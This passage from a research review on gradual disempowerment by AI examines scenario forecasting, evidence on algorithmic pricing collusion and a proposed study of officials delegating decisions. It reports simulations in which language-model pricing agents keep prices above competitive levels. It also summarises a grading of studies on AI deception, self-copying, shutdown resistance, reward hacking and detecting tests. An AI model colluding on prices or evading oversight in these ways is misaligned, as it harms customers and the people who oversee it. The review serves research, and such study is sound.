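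It also depends on what owners do with their savings. In this version of the model the savings disappear from the economy, which Imas acknowledges is a strong assumption. Citrini's memo describes a company that used to spend $100 million on staff and $5 million on AI, and now spends $70 million on staff and $20 million on AI. At Imas's rates, the workers' lost $30 million reduces spending by $27 million. Suppose the AI suppliers spend all of their extra $15 million. The company's owners also gain $15 million and spend $3 million of it. Total spending falls by $9 million if the owners leave the other $12 million idle, and rises by $3 million if they invest it.

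Imas therefore added investment to the model. In his example, investment would have to rise from 15% to more than 50% of output to keep the economy at its original size. Normally, lower interest rates would encourage people to invest more, but if rates cannot fall far enough, output drops to about 37.

He considers this unlikely. Labour's share of income would have to fall far and quickly, the rich would have to stop finding new things to want, and nobody would have to be using the idle savings to develop products for them. Governments would also have to do nothing, even though they could, for example, give everyone a stake in a national investment fund, as Alaska does with its oil money. Under milder assumptions, weak demand still slows growth but does not reverse it.

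A slower change of this kind has a precedent in the "Engels' pause" of the early Industrial Revolution, when British output per person grew while wages stagnated, as Lichtenberg (2026) describes in *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*. Imas also warns that GDP figures would not show how badly such a change hurt people. Kulveit and colleagues' relative disempowerment, in which people lose influence while the economy grows, would fit Imas's conclusions and would not require a crash.

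### Why the market fall proves nothing

On the Monday after the memo appeared, the Dow Jones index of 30 large American companies fell about 800 points, or less than 2%. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested this might be the first market dip partly caused by "a self-published work of fiction".

The memo contained no new facts, and nobody knows how much of the fall it caused. As Krugman points out, the Supreme Court had just struck down most of President Trump's tariffs, Trump had announced new ones, and investors were worried about an American attack on Iran.

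Even if the memo had caused the whole fall, the fall would not make its story more likely. A frightening memo that millions of people discuss can push prices down whether it is right or wrong, so the likelihood ratio is close to one. Some investors may have sold only because they expected others to sell. The fall would have been better evidence if the sellers had known something not in the memo, such as how many of their own customers were cancelling software contracts.

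### What has happened since

Citrini's dated figures allow a better test. In the memo, the United States has fewer than 5.5 million job openings in October 2026 and about 1.7 unemployed people for each one. That implies roughly 9.4 million unemployed people, or about 5.5% of a labour force of about 170 million.

The memo was wrong about the unemployment rate, which was actually 4.1% in October and 4.0% in November (Rainey, 2026, *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*). The low rate is partly misleading, because the labour force had shrunk by a million in a year and people who stop looking for work do not count as unemployed. But if all of those million people had been looking for work, the rate would still have been only about 4.6%.

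Other figures look more like Citrini's story. Employers cut 6,000 jobs in November, when economists had expected them to add 90,000. PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) reported that officials had also removed 78,000 jobs from their estimates for September and October. Hourly pay had risen by 3% in a year and prices by 3.7%. Pay also falls behind prices for most of 2026 in Citrini's memo.

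These figures have other explanations. CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) linked the hiring slowdown to high interest rates and inflation. Leisure and hospitality lost 31,000 jobs, the most of any industry Rainey lists, while investment in AI helped manufacturers add 13,000. One economist called the jobs report "awesomely strong" because so few people who wanted a job did not have one.

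The memo's recession does not start until 2027, so its main claim is still unresolved. Suppose that in February a reader gave the full story a 5% chance, and thought unemployment this low would be three times as likely if the story was false as if it was true. Her estimate should now be a little under 2%. The same unemployment figure would barely reduce the probability of a slower version in which the same events take ten years.

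### The arithmetic of detail

The five links of the disempowerment chain, at 80% each, gave a probability of about 33%. Detailed stories have many more steps. If a scenario has 20 steps, and each has a 95% chance given the ones before, the whole story has a chance of about 36%. Adding a plausible detail makes a story less likely, even if readers find it more convincing.

Experts make this mistake too. *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, describes an experiment at a 1982 forecasting conference. One group of participants estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two powers would then break off relations. The second group gave a higher probability, 0.47% compared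 with 0.14%, although its scenario included the first group's event and so could not be more likely.

The arithmetic can also mislead critics, because the same harm may come about in other ways. Suppose one route to a harm has a 33% chance, and two unrelated routes have a 20% chance each. The chance that at least one happens is 1 − (0.67 × 0.8 × 0.8), or about 57%. In practice the routes would probably share some steps, such as AI becoming cheap enough to replace most workers, which would lower the total. A critic who finds an unlikely step in a scenario has shown that this route is unlikely, but may have shown little about how likely the harm is. An author who appeals to other routes should have to name them.

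Many details are also unnecessary to the ending. A reader can find out which ones matter by removing each event and asking whether the ending would still follow. For Citrini's memo, the answers might be:

| Event | Would there still be a crisis without it? |
|---|---|
| Shopping agents avoid credit card fees | Yes, because office workers still lose their jobs |
| Software companies default on their loans | There would still be a recession, but perhaps no financial crisis |
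| Companies dismiss office workers in large numbers | No |
| Those workers find no comparable jobs | No, because their spending would recover |
| Owners neither spend nor invest most of what companies save | No, because their money would replace the lost wages |
| The government fails to replace lost incomes | Probably not, or a much milder one |

Most of the memo's vivid detail is in the first two rows, but its conclusion depends on the other four. A reader who gave each of those four a 50% chance, assuming the ones before it had happened, would estimate the probability of the crisis at about 6%.

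### How earlier forecasts have fared

*AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo and others published in April 2025, is unusually well suited to scoring because it makes many dated predictions. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace on the measures that could be quantified, and that most of the other predictions were on schedule. At 65% of the scenario's pace, a development it placed two years after publication would take about three years. Kokotajlo and his co-authors were grading their own predictions, but outsiders can repeat the exercise because the predictions were published in advance.

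A forecast can also come true despite bad reasoning, so the reasoning needs checking separately. The blogger titotal did this in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025). In one version of the model behind the scenario's dates, the length of task that AI can complete keeps doubling, and each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. If the first doubling takes 5 months, infinitely many doublings take 5 / (1 − 0.9), or 50 months, in total. The assumption about doubling times therefore largely determines the date, because the curve reaches tasks of any length in just over four years, almost regardless of what AI can do today.

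*AI 2027* predicted somewhat faster progress than occurred, but most other forecasts predicted too little. Benjamin Todd reviewed 18 months of forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026). The public and superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting tournaments, underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it by less, and the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd himself had predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% by September. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annual revenue of $90 billion by the end of the year, but by Todd's count they had reached $100 billion by July.

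Those are forecasts of what AI can do and how much people pay for it. Forecasts of its effects on society need separate scoring, because those effects depend on how firms, voters and governments react. AI researchers also treat the two differently. In a 2023 survey that Sarma and colleagues cite, the researchers' median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour. Some of the gap may come from the wording of the questions, which can shift answers by 10 to 15 years. The 2047 date already looks too late given the progress that Todd describes, but that progress does not show how long full automation would take to follow.

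Predictions about social media show the risk of assuming that a technology's effects follow from its design. Cass Sunstein in 2001 and Eli Pariser in 2011 feared that personalised media would shut people inside "filter bubbles" of opinions they already agreed with. Personalised media arrived much as they expected, but its effects on opinion have been harder to find. In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (2023), Brendan Nyhan, Jaime Settle and colleagues reported that about half of what a typical American user saw on Facebook came from like-minded sources. During the 2020 election campaign, the researchers cut this material by about a third for some of 23,377 users and found no measurable change in how polarised those users' attitudes were. The experiment lasted three months, so it cannot rule out an effect that takes years to build up.

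The philosopher Seth Lazar uses filter bubbles as an example of a failed prediction in *Anticipatory AI Ethics* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. He also says a prediction can fail because people act on it. Researchers warned early that machine learning could discriminate against minorities, and he thinks the harm has been smaller than they feared because developers took notice. He doesn't measure this effect, and the warnings came too late for the Dutch parents. Crediting a warning with preventing harm would require evidence that developers or officials acted differently because of it.

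A handful of famous examples is weak evidence, because critics remember the failures that suit their argument. Sarma and colleagues note that the field has too few forecasts with known outcomes to tell whose probabilities deserve trust. Still, the record suggests that being right about AI's test scores gives little reason to trust a forecaster about its effects on democracy.

### Lazar's technological horizon

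Lazar proposes a limit on how far ahead researchers should look. His technological horizon is the set of possible futures that people can understand reasonably well from what they know about today's AI and institutions. Beyond it, a writer has to invent both the technology and the society that uses it, with very little to constrain either.

Within the horizon, Lazar would ask which hazards and opportunities would arise if plausible extensions of today's systems entered roughly today's world, rather than predict how everything will turn out. For example, AI agents that carry out long tasks would arrive in an economy where a few technology companies already control the main platforms, so he expects the agents to concentrate power further unless something counteracts this. He does not claim that those companies will end up in control, since other forces may be stronger.

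Lazar suspects AI that transforms every part of society lies within the horizon. He sees a real chance that it will arrive within the next decade. If it does, he argues, it will probably resemble existing systems, and society will still be similar enough to today's for people to make sensible projections. People who expect a very different kind of AI, or a very different world by the time it arrives, should place it outside the horizon. He also warns that if AI changes everything, a scenario in which only the technology changes is less realistic than one that also traces how institutions change.

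By this standard, the early links of the disempowerment chain are suitable subjects for a scenario, because companies already compete on cost and AI already does some of their work. The last link is much harder to judge. It describes states that have run on AI for years, with different laws, different sources of income and citizens who may have forgotten how to do without it. Kulveit and colleagues partly meet Lazar's demand by explaining how today's institutions could become those states. But each link is a little further from anything researchers have observed, so confidence should fall with each one.

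### Resistance, conflict and national difference

A scenario that stays within the horizon can still leave out how people would react. In August 2026 Petr Jedlička, of the Czech Academy of Sciences, made this criticism of Kasirzadeh and of Kulveit and colleagues in *Why do we need social singularity?*. He argues that their scenarios contain only feedback that makes matters worse, with each loss of influence causing another and hardly anyone organising to stop it.

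He finds this implausible given the history. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. The people AI displaces may be better at organising than those workers were, since many are highly skilled professionals. He imagines a political conflict between them and a bloc of people whose jobs and investments depend on AI. That conflict could slow the technology, redirect it or turn violent.

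He also expects countries to diverge. The European Union has stricter AI laws and stronger protection for workers than the United States, and China's government can control both the technology and what people say about it. A scenario with a single worldwide path to disempowerment leaves out these differences. Early choices can also have lasting effects, as when Britain's Gauge Act of 1846 set the track width for most new railways.

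Beliefs about AI may change events before the technology does. A bank can fail because customers who expect it to fail withdraw their money. Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for a sudden break in society caused by people's expectations of advanced AI. The reaction to Citrini's memo could be a very small example, if the memo did move the market.

*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) builds on the disempowerment argument. It describes governments that attend to visible crises, lose the staff who could plan ahead, and so delegate more to AI. In Sahoo's simulations, standard safeguards delay the point of no return from 15–20 years to 25–35 years but do not prevent it. This result is weak evidence about real governments because it follows mostly from the scenario's design, in which every mechanism reinforces the others.

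Citrini's memo does better on Jedlička's test than the academic scenarios do. In it, protesters block the entrances of AI companies for three weeks, politicians argue over a tax on computing, and India suffers while Taiwan and South Korea prosper. But none of this changes the outcome. A better scenario would include at least one point at which resistance might succeed, and explain what would determine whether it does.

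Kulveit and colleagues have a reply to Jedlička, who himself notes that they expect an AI-enhanced security apparatus to hold off a revolt. They argue more broadly that protest works largely because states and firms need the people who protest. The British government, for example, needed loyal soldiers to put down the machine-breakers. If AI systems did the policing as well as the work, strikers and rioters would have much less to bargain with. Competition is also a partial answer to the point about national difference, because a country that kept people in charge at great cost might fall behind the others.

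The reply is strongest for the late stages of the scenario. Before then, people would have a reason to resist, because AI would be taking over work, and the means to do so, because governments would still need workers, taxpayers and soldiers. Competition also does not make all countries alike. Rich democracies have traded with one another for generations and still have very different taxes and labour laws.

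Labour disputes could provide some evidence. Hollywood's writers went on strike for almost five months in 2023 and won limits on how studios could use AI, but the studios still needed them to write. A strike at a company that could use AI to do the strikers' work would be a better test. If the workers won anyway, through the courts, an election or a boycott, that would support Jedlička's objection. If they lost even with the public on their side, that would favour Kulveit and colleagues.

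## Combining field evidence with models and scenarios

Field evidence, models and scenarios have different weaknesses, so researchers can use each to check the others. Research on pricing software is a good example. Many firms let programs set their prices, and economists worried that competing programs might learn to keep prices high without anyone telling them to. This would be a system-level harm. Each program would make money for its owner, as intended, and customers would pay more because of how the programs interacted.

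### Programs that learned to keep prices high

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, had two programs repeatedly sell competing products to simulated customers. In each period, the programs received both prices from the previous period, and each chose one of 15 prices at the same time as the other. Each program then received its own profit figure. Each product cost 1 to make and would have sold for about 1.47 under ordinary competition, or roughly 1.9 if a monopolist had owned both firms.

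The programs used Q-learning, a form of trial and error. Each program kept a table of 3,375 values, one for each of the 15 prices in each of 225 possible situations. After every period it updated one of them:

new value = (1 − α) × old value + α × (profit + δ × best value in the next situation)

Here α is the speed of learning and δ is the weight given to future profit. With α at 0.15, an old value of 4 and an estimate of 6 from the latest experience give a new value of 4.3. The programs chose prices at random at first and later mostly chose the price with the highest value.

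The researchers measured extra profit on a scale from 0% (competition) to 100% (monopoly). Across 10,000 combinations of learning speed and experimentation, extra profit averaged between 70% and 90%.

High prices alone do not prove collusion, because the programs might have failed to discover that a price cut would be profitable. The researchers therefore forced one program to cut its price for a single period. The other program cut its price in response, and both usually returned to high prices within five to seven periods. In more than 95% of cases, the program that cut first ended up worse off. When the researchers removed the programs' memory of past prices, so that neither could punish a price cut, most of the extra profit disappeared.

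Critics doubted that pricing programs would learn to collude in real markets. In one typical setting, the programs needed 850,000 periods on average to settle. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (Frick, 2026) reports that German petrol stations changed their prices about once an hour. At that rate, 850,000 periods would take 97 years. A survey, *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025), found little evidence that firms widely use Q-learning to set prices.

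High prices also depended on which programs were competing. When Calvano and colleagues paired trained programs with new opponents, the extra profit fell from 85% to about 20%, although it recovered much faster than it had first developed. *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* (2025) cites another study in which prices became competitive when programs faced opponents from outside their training. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) discusses other critics, who attributed the high prices to programs that had not explored enough. The forced price cuts are partial evidence against that criticism, since cutting the price was unprofitable in most cases.

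### The search in German petrol stations

Since 2013, German petrol stations have had to report every price change to the government in real time. Pricing software became widely available to them in 2017. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) used the price records in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* to study the market after the software arrived.

The researchers had no list of the stations that used the software, so they looked for abrupt changes in how stations set prices. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Clark and Ershov, 2023), a summary of the study by two of the researchers, describes the method. For each station, the team looked for the week with the sharpest change in each of four measures: the number of price changes per day, the speed of response to competitors, the response to crude oil prices, and the response to local weather. They counted a station as an adopter if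 at least two of these changes came within four weeks of each other. About 20% of stations qualified. Most of the changes came in the summer of 2017, which suggests that the method was detecting the new software.

Stations that bought software may have differed from the others, for example by having better managers. To reduce this problem, the researchers predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted. A head office that subsidises software for all its stations is unlikely to do so because of one manager. Using this method, they estimated that adoption raised margins (the difference between retail and wholesale prices) by about 15%. The estimate could still be wrong if brands changed their pricing in other ways at the same time.

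Higher margins would not prove that competition had weakened, since software that predicted demand better could also raise them. But the two explanations imply different patterns:

| | Station with no local competitor | Only some local competitors adopt | All local competitors adopt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software predicts demand better | Margin rises | Adopters' margins rise | Margins rise |
| Programs learn not to undercut each other | No change | Little or no change | Margins rise after a delay |
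| Result in Germany | No clear change | No change | Margins rose by almost 40%, starting after about a year |

The one-year delay comes from an earlier draft, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021). It used three signs of adoption instead of four, counted about 30% of stations as adopters, and reported an average rise in margins of 9%. These figures depend on how the team identified adopters. The most distinctive result changed much less. In the draft, margins rose by about 38% where two competing stations both adopted, and did not change where only one did.

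The draft also found that when both stations had adopted, each became more likely to respond to a rival's price cut with an immediate cut of its own, but not more likely to follow a price rise. This resembles the punishment that Calvano and colleagues saw in their simulation.

### What remains unproved

The German study is good evidence that pricing software weakened competition between petrol stations, but weaker evidence that separate programs learned to collude, because the researchers never saw the software. They did not know whether neighbouring stations used the same product. If the stations did, a shared supplier might have coordinated their prices. Clark and Ershov also say they know of no direct evidence that any brand or software company behaved anticompetitively.

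The timing does not fit the simulation either, because a year of hourly price changes is far too short for the original programs to settle. Frick tried a newer kind of program that learns about similar prices together instead of one at a time. It could reach high prices within 50,000 periods, which is still nearly six years of hourly changes. The threat of punishment made a one-period price cut unprofitable in only 36% of simulations. Real software may learn faster because it starts with historical data, but people outside the companies cannot easily check this.

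Simple price matching is another possible explanation. If a station instantly matches every price cut, its rival gains little by cutting, even if neither program has learned anything. The year-long delay fits this explanation less well, unless stations took that long to discover that cuts were no longer profitable.

In a later study of American flats, *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*, Calder-Wang and Kim (2026) examined rents from 2005 to 2019 and found prices rising in a different way. Some of the software's effect was a faster response to the market. During the 2008–2010 recession, buildings that used it charged lower rents and filled more flats than similar buildings that did not. During the recovery they charged more and had more empty flats.

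The researchers then estimated tenants' demand in ten cities and compared a model in which each manager maximised their own profit with one in which managers who used the same software maximised their joint profit. The second model fitted the data better, and implied rents about $25 a month higher per flat in 2019. They found no significant evidence of coordination between users of different software, so the coordination looks more like the effect of a shared supplier than of separate programs learning to collude. They could not see how it arose. A preliminary paper by Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues (2026), *Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination*, examines whether pooled information could explain the higher rents without collusion.

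Large language models weaken the objection about speed, because they are already trained when a firm starts using them. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) told language-model agents to maximise long-term profit in a market like the one Calvano and colleagues had simulated. The agents quickly reached prices above the competitive level. They charged more when their instructions repeated the importance of long-term profit than when they were told that lower prices could increase sales. When the researchers inserted worries about a price war into an agent's written reasoning, it set higher prices, which suggests that such worries contributed to the high prices. The main results also hold for GPT-5.2, according to an August 2026 version of the paper.

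How firms set up their agents also affects prices. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) found that agents could keep prices high if they set one price each period after reading the full history of both firms' prices. When both firms' agents instead worked from summaries and chose a range of prices to draw from over the next 25 periods, prices moved towards the competitive level. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) found that high prices were also harder to sustain when some agents were less patient than others.

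These language-model results all come from simulations and cannot explain what happened at German petrol stations in 2017, but they suggest a new field test. Fish and colleagues cite reports that airlines including Delta and Virgin Atlantic have adopted generative AI pricing tools. If these tools weaken competition, as the German software seems to have done, fares should rise more on routes where every airline uses them than on routes where only one does.

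### A procedure for other harms

Researchers can apply the same approach to other system-level harms:

1. Build a model of the suspected mechanism, and find a result that other explanations do not predict.
2. Write down where the result should and should not appear, and how long it should take. Then search field data for it.
3. Do fieldwork in places where the result appeared and in places where it did not, to check whether the mechanism was at work.
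4. Correct the model where it was wrong, and use it to predict something new.

The German study lacks the third step. A fieldworker could ask station managers which software they use, how often they override it and what the supplier told them about competitors. Clark and Ershov recommend a census of the software and suggest that regulators test pricing programs in simulated markets. In such a test, a regulator could cut a rival's price, as Calvano and colleagues did, and see how the program responds.

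### Starting from fieldwork or a scenario

The work can also start in the field. Suppose a fieldworker in a benefits office notices that officials read every AI-drafted decision on quiet days but sign some unread when the queue is long. A modeller can use this pattern as a rule in a simulation instead of inventing one.

The rule may have effects that nobody in the office can see. Suppose one draft in ten is wrong, and handling the resulting complaint takes as long as reading 15 drafts. Signing a draft unread then saves one reading today but adds, on average, the work of 1.5 readings later. Officials who skip drafts to shorten the queue will eventually make it longer, and so skip more. The simulation therefore predicts that complaints will rise some weeks after a backlog, which the fieldworker can check in the office's records.

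Researchers can also start with a scenario and break it into steps they can measure. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, developed a six-step method for this and tested it mainly on cyberattacks. They choose representative scenarios and divide each into quantities such as the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes, the chance of success and the damage. They estimate what these quantities would be without AI, choose indicators of what AI can do, and ask experts how the quantities would change as the indicators rose. Finally, they combine the estimates in thousands of random draws to get a range of possible losses.

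To test whether reviewers were paying attention, researchers secretly changed three of the 12 probabilities they sent to one expert. The expert objected to all three. This is reassuring, but the test included only one person.

The first four steps are also useful for a scenario in which officials lose control of their decisions. The figures below are invented:

| | Officials write the drafts | AI writes the drafts |
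|---|---|---|
| Decisions per year | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Wrong drafts | 6,000 (6%) | 4,000 (4%) |
| Wrong drafts that reviewers miss | 1,500 (25%) | 1,600 (40%) |
| Missed errors that appeals do not correct | 750 (50%) | 1,200 (75%) |

The AI system makes a third fewer mistakes than the officials, but 60% more mistakes go uncorrected. Researchers would need different methods to fill in each row. They could measure the error rate with an audit, plant errors to see how many the reviewers miss, and use records and interviews to explain why appeals fail.

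The calculation is wrong if the steps depend on each other in ways the percentages don't reflect. For example, if officials also used the AI system to answer appeals, it might repeat its original mistake every time, leaving all 1,600 missed errors uncorrected. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) say in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* that published attempts to quantify AI risk tend to overlook such dependence.

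Murray and colleagues do not claim that their method works for diffuse risks that develop through cascading effects, such as labour market disruption. Gradual disempowerment is such a risk, so the method is more useful for studying one office or one link in the chain of effects than for studying the whole chain.

### A proposed study of delegation

Researchers could test one link, namely whether officials keep real control after they delegate decisions to AI. The design below is a proposal with illustrative numbers.

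Officials have real control if they notice wrong drafts, can get them changed and can still decide cases without the system. The claim to test is that this control declines within two years of adoption, even if the system remains as accurate as before.

The study would cover 24 municipal benefits offices in one country, all planning to buy the same AI drafting system. Researchers would take baseline measurements in every office during 2027. A lottery would then select 12 offices to start using the system in January 2028, while the other 12 would wait until January 2030 and serve as the comparison group. Without a lottery, the offices that went first might be unusually well run or desperate. Officials in the waiting offices would review drafts written by colleagues, so researchers could give both groups the same tests.

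Every three months, the researchers would record these leading indicators:

- how many of 50 planted errors the reviewers in each office catch, and how many correct drafts they reject
- how long the office takes to correct an error after a reviewer reports it
- how accurately officials decide a sample of cases without AI
- how long decisions take to change after the council changes a rule

The backlog simulation predicts a distinctive pattern that researchers can look for. If officials skip checks because they are short of time, the catch rate should fall most in offices with long queues, and complaints should rise some weeks later. If they stop checking because the system is usually right, the catch rate should fall in quiet offices too. Fieldworkers would then visit three offices where the rate had fallen sharply and three where it had held steady, without knowing which were which. They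 might find that officials had stopped reading the drafts, or that officials still noticed errors but no longer reported them.

Everyone involved should agree before the study on which results would count against the claim. Suppose its supporters say it implies that, after two years, the catch rate will be at least 10 percentage points lower in the AI offices than in the comparison group. The study would count against the claim if it ruled out a gap that large and found no loss of accuracy when officials worked without AI.

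With 50 planted errors per office, chance alone would give a margin of error of about 4.5 points on the difference between the groups. But some offices catch errors better than others, and if their true catch rates typically differ from the average by about 8 points, the margin grows to roughly 8 points. A measured gap of 1 point would then rule out a true gap of 10, but a measured gap of 5 would not. The baseline measurements from 2027 could reduce this uncertainty.

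The review date would be 31 March 2030, and the researchers would publish the results whatever they were. Anyone who thinks that control takes longer than two years to decline should propose a later date before the study starts. The supplier would also have to record every update to the system, because researchers could otherwise mistake the effect of a new version for a change in the officials.

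A clear decline would show that these officials had lost some control over individual decisions, but not that the government had become less responsive to voters, which is a later step in the chain. Officials might also read more carefully because they knew they were being studied, which could hide a decline.

### How combined evidence can mislead

Several sources may support a claim less strongly than they seem to when some repeat others. Suppose a claim starts with a 10% chance of being true, or odds of 1 to 9, and two sources each have a likelihood ratio of 3. The first source raises the odds to 3 to 9, or a 25% chance. The second raises them to 9 to 9, or 50%, if it is independent of the first, but leaves them unchanged if it only repeats the first.

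Sources often partly overlap. Suppose that, given the first source's result, the second source's result is only 1.5 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. The odds that the claim is true are then 4.5 to 9, a probability of about 33%. One way to look for overlap is to ask what mistake would make both sources wrong.

The 2021 draft, 2023 summary and 2024 article on pricing all report one study of German petrol stations, so they should count as one piece of evidence. Frick's simulation and the language-model experiments by Fish and colleagues use different programs from the original Q-learning study but much the same simulated market, so all three could be misleading if that market is unrealistic. The Amazon evidence is more independent because it comes from real sellers. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) cites research that found patterns on Amazon consistent with tacit collusion,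 which means keeping prices high without an explicit agreement.

The same problem can arise when a simulation's rules come from fieldwork. If simulated officials sign drafts unread on busy days because a fieldworker saw real officials do so, the simulation does not confirm her observation. It can provide further evidence only through a new prediction, such as the later rise in complaints.

A model can also match a case because its builder adjusted it until it matched. Suppose a simulation of the Dutch benefits scandal has five settings with three options each, which makes 243 versions. If each version had an independent 2% chance of matching the case by luck, the chance of at least one match would be 99%. Such a match would be almost no evidence of what caused the scandal.

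A better test uses cases the modeller has not seen. In the proposed study, she could fit her simulation to six of the offices that use AI, then predict the results in the other six. The simulation by Calvano and colleagues passes a similar test in the German petrol study, because they did not use German prices to set it up.

### The climate precedent

Climate scientists use a similar procedure, called attribution, to estimate how much of global warming people have caused. In 1967 Syukuro Manabe and Richard Wetherald calculated that more carbon dioxide would warm the lower atmosphere but cool the stratosphere above it. Balloons and satellites later recorded this pattern, although scientists had to allow for ozone loss, which also cools the stratosphere. A brighter Sun would warm both layers, so the pattern helps to distinguish warming caused by carbon dioxide from warming caused by the Sun,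 much as results from areas where only some petrol stations adopted software help to distinguish weaker competition from better forecasting.

Scientists also use models to study single events. They simulate the climate with and without human influence and compare how often such an event occurs. In 2004 Peter Stott, Dáithí Stone and Myles Allen estimated that human influence had very likely at least doubled the risk of a heatwave like the one in Europe in 2003. If a cause doubles the risk of an event, about half of such events would not have happened without that cause.

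Researchers cannot simulate a country without AI the way climate scientists simulate the climate. Climate models rest partly on physical laws that do not change, and scientists can check them against more than a century of temperature records. No comparable laws describe how a ministry behaves. AI systems may change several times during a study, and officials may start checking drafts more carefully after reading a prediction that they will stop.

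Social researchers can still compare offices that use AI with offices that don't, whereas climate scientists have no second Earth without human emissions to study. This advantage may not last. The comparison group in the proposed study would start using AI in January 2030, and if most other offices had done so by then, later researchers would have few offices without AI left for comparison.

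## Judging whether the evidence is strong enough to act on

A government that regulates AI before it understands a risk may adopt ineffective measures that are hard to remove, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) call this the evidence dilemma in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which had more than 100 expert contributors and deliberately recommends no policies. They consider the evidence on some risks robust, including harm from AI-generated media. For risks that depend on future AI, the evidence comes from models, laboratory studies and theory.

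Gradual disempowerment makes the dilemma worse. If the last step in the chain happens as described and the change becomes hard to reverse, conclusive evidence might arrive too late to act on. But the later steps also have the weakest evidence, so early measures against them are the most likely to be misdirected.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), written to advise the state, uses internet security as an example of waiting too long to act. Researchers were warning about weak computer security by the 1970s. In 1988 a graduate student, Robert Tappan Morris, released a program meant to count the machines on the internet, and it compromised 5% to 10% of them within a day. Governments mostly responded to individual incidents, and by the time the internet became commercial, its weaknesses were very hard to remove.

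The same work argues that policymakers need not wait for observed harm, since nobody has to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would do great damage. That is true, but forecasts about institutions rest on weaker theory than the well-tested physics behind that prediction, so they need more checking.

### Grading studies of loss of control

Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, graded the evidence that AI systems could escape their developers' control. They took eight properties from published accounts of how this might happen:

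- agency, or planning and acting independently
- copying itself to other computers
- persuasion
- strategic deception
- resisting shutdown
- situational awareness, such as knowing when it is being tested
- reward hacking, or exploiting flaws in how training scores its behaviour
- goal misgeneralisation, or learning a wrong goal that looked right in training

They chose 19 studies, some of which tested several properties, which made 25 assessments. Three of the researchers scored each assessment for construct validity, external validity and content validity, which is whether a test covers all the important parts of what it measures. Each score was "reasonable", "caution" or "insufficient", and the majority decided. Fixed rules then turned the three scores into a grade:

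| Scores | Grade if the study supports the property | Grade if it counts against the property |
|---|---|---|
| At least two "reasonable", none "insufficient" | Highly plausible | Highly implausible |
| At least two "caution", none "insufficient" | Weakly plausible | Weakly implausible |
| Any "insufficient" | Speculative | Speculative |

A property is graded highly plausible overall if at least one study earned that grade and none was graded implausible. Otherwise, its grade follows the majority of the weaker studies, or is speculative if they are evenly split. Strategic deception, for example, had four weakly plausible assessments, two speculative and one weakly implausible, so it was graded weakly plausible. Self-copying had one weak result in each direction, so it was graded speculative. Six of the eight properties were graded weakly plausible, and Uuk and colleagues also describe loss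 of control in general as weakly plausible.

Situational awareness was the only property graded weakly implausible, and that grade already looks out of date. The studies tested models released by mid-2025, and in February 2026 Bengio and colleagues reported that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use.

The grades also depend on how strict the raters are. All three agreed on 45 of the 75 scores, and two of the three agreed on another 29. The raters could see AI-generated lists of possible flaws, so their scores may not have been fully independent. The researchers estimate that stricter raters would have called most of the properties speculative, while more generous ones would have called agency and strategic deception highly plausible.

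### Why "weakly plausible" is not a probability

A grade describes the quality and direction of the evidence. A property could be almost certain to appear in future AI and still get a poor grade, because the most realistic test, such as letting a model try to escape, would be too dangerous to run. Uuk and colleagues did not combine the eight grades into an estimate for loss of control, because nobody knows how the properties interact.

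The grades also do not combine the way probabilities do. If four independent studies each had a likelihood ratio of 1.5, together they would raise a 10% chance to 36%. Under the grading rules, however, four weakly plausible studies give a property the same grade as one. A regulator who wants to weigh a measure's cost against the harm it might prevent therefore needs a separate estimate of the probability of that harm.

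Uuk and colleagues looked only at active loss of control, in which an AI system resists or evades oversight. They left out passive loss of control, in which people hand over important decisions to AI systems because of competition or trust, until they can no longer supervise those decisions. Passive loss of control is the kind closest to gradual disempowerment, so the grades provide almost no evidence for or against it.

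### Trying the scale on petrol stations

The study of pricing software at German petrol stations is a useful test of whether the scale suits system-level harm. The claim that the software weakened competition seems to have reasonable construct validity, because better forecasting would not explain where margins rose. There is reason for caution about content validity, since higher margins are only one way software could harm customers, and about external validity, since the data come from one industry in one country. The study would be graded weakly plausible.

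The study's construct validity would probably be too weak to support the claim that separate programs learned to collude, so the grade for that claim would fall to speculative. One study can receive different grades for different claims, which is a strength of the scale.

However, the scale has no score for whether the study identified the cause. A careless comparison of prices before and after 2017 might have earned the same grade. Several of the questions about external validity, such as whether the prompts brought out everything a model could do, also make sense only for laboratory tests.

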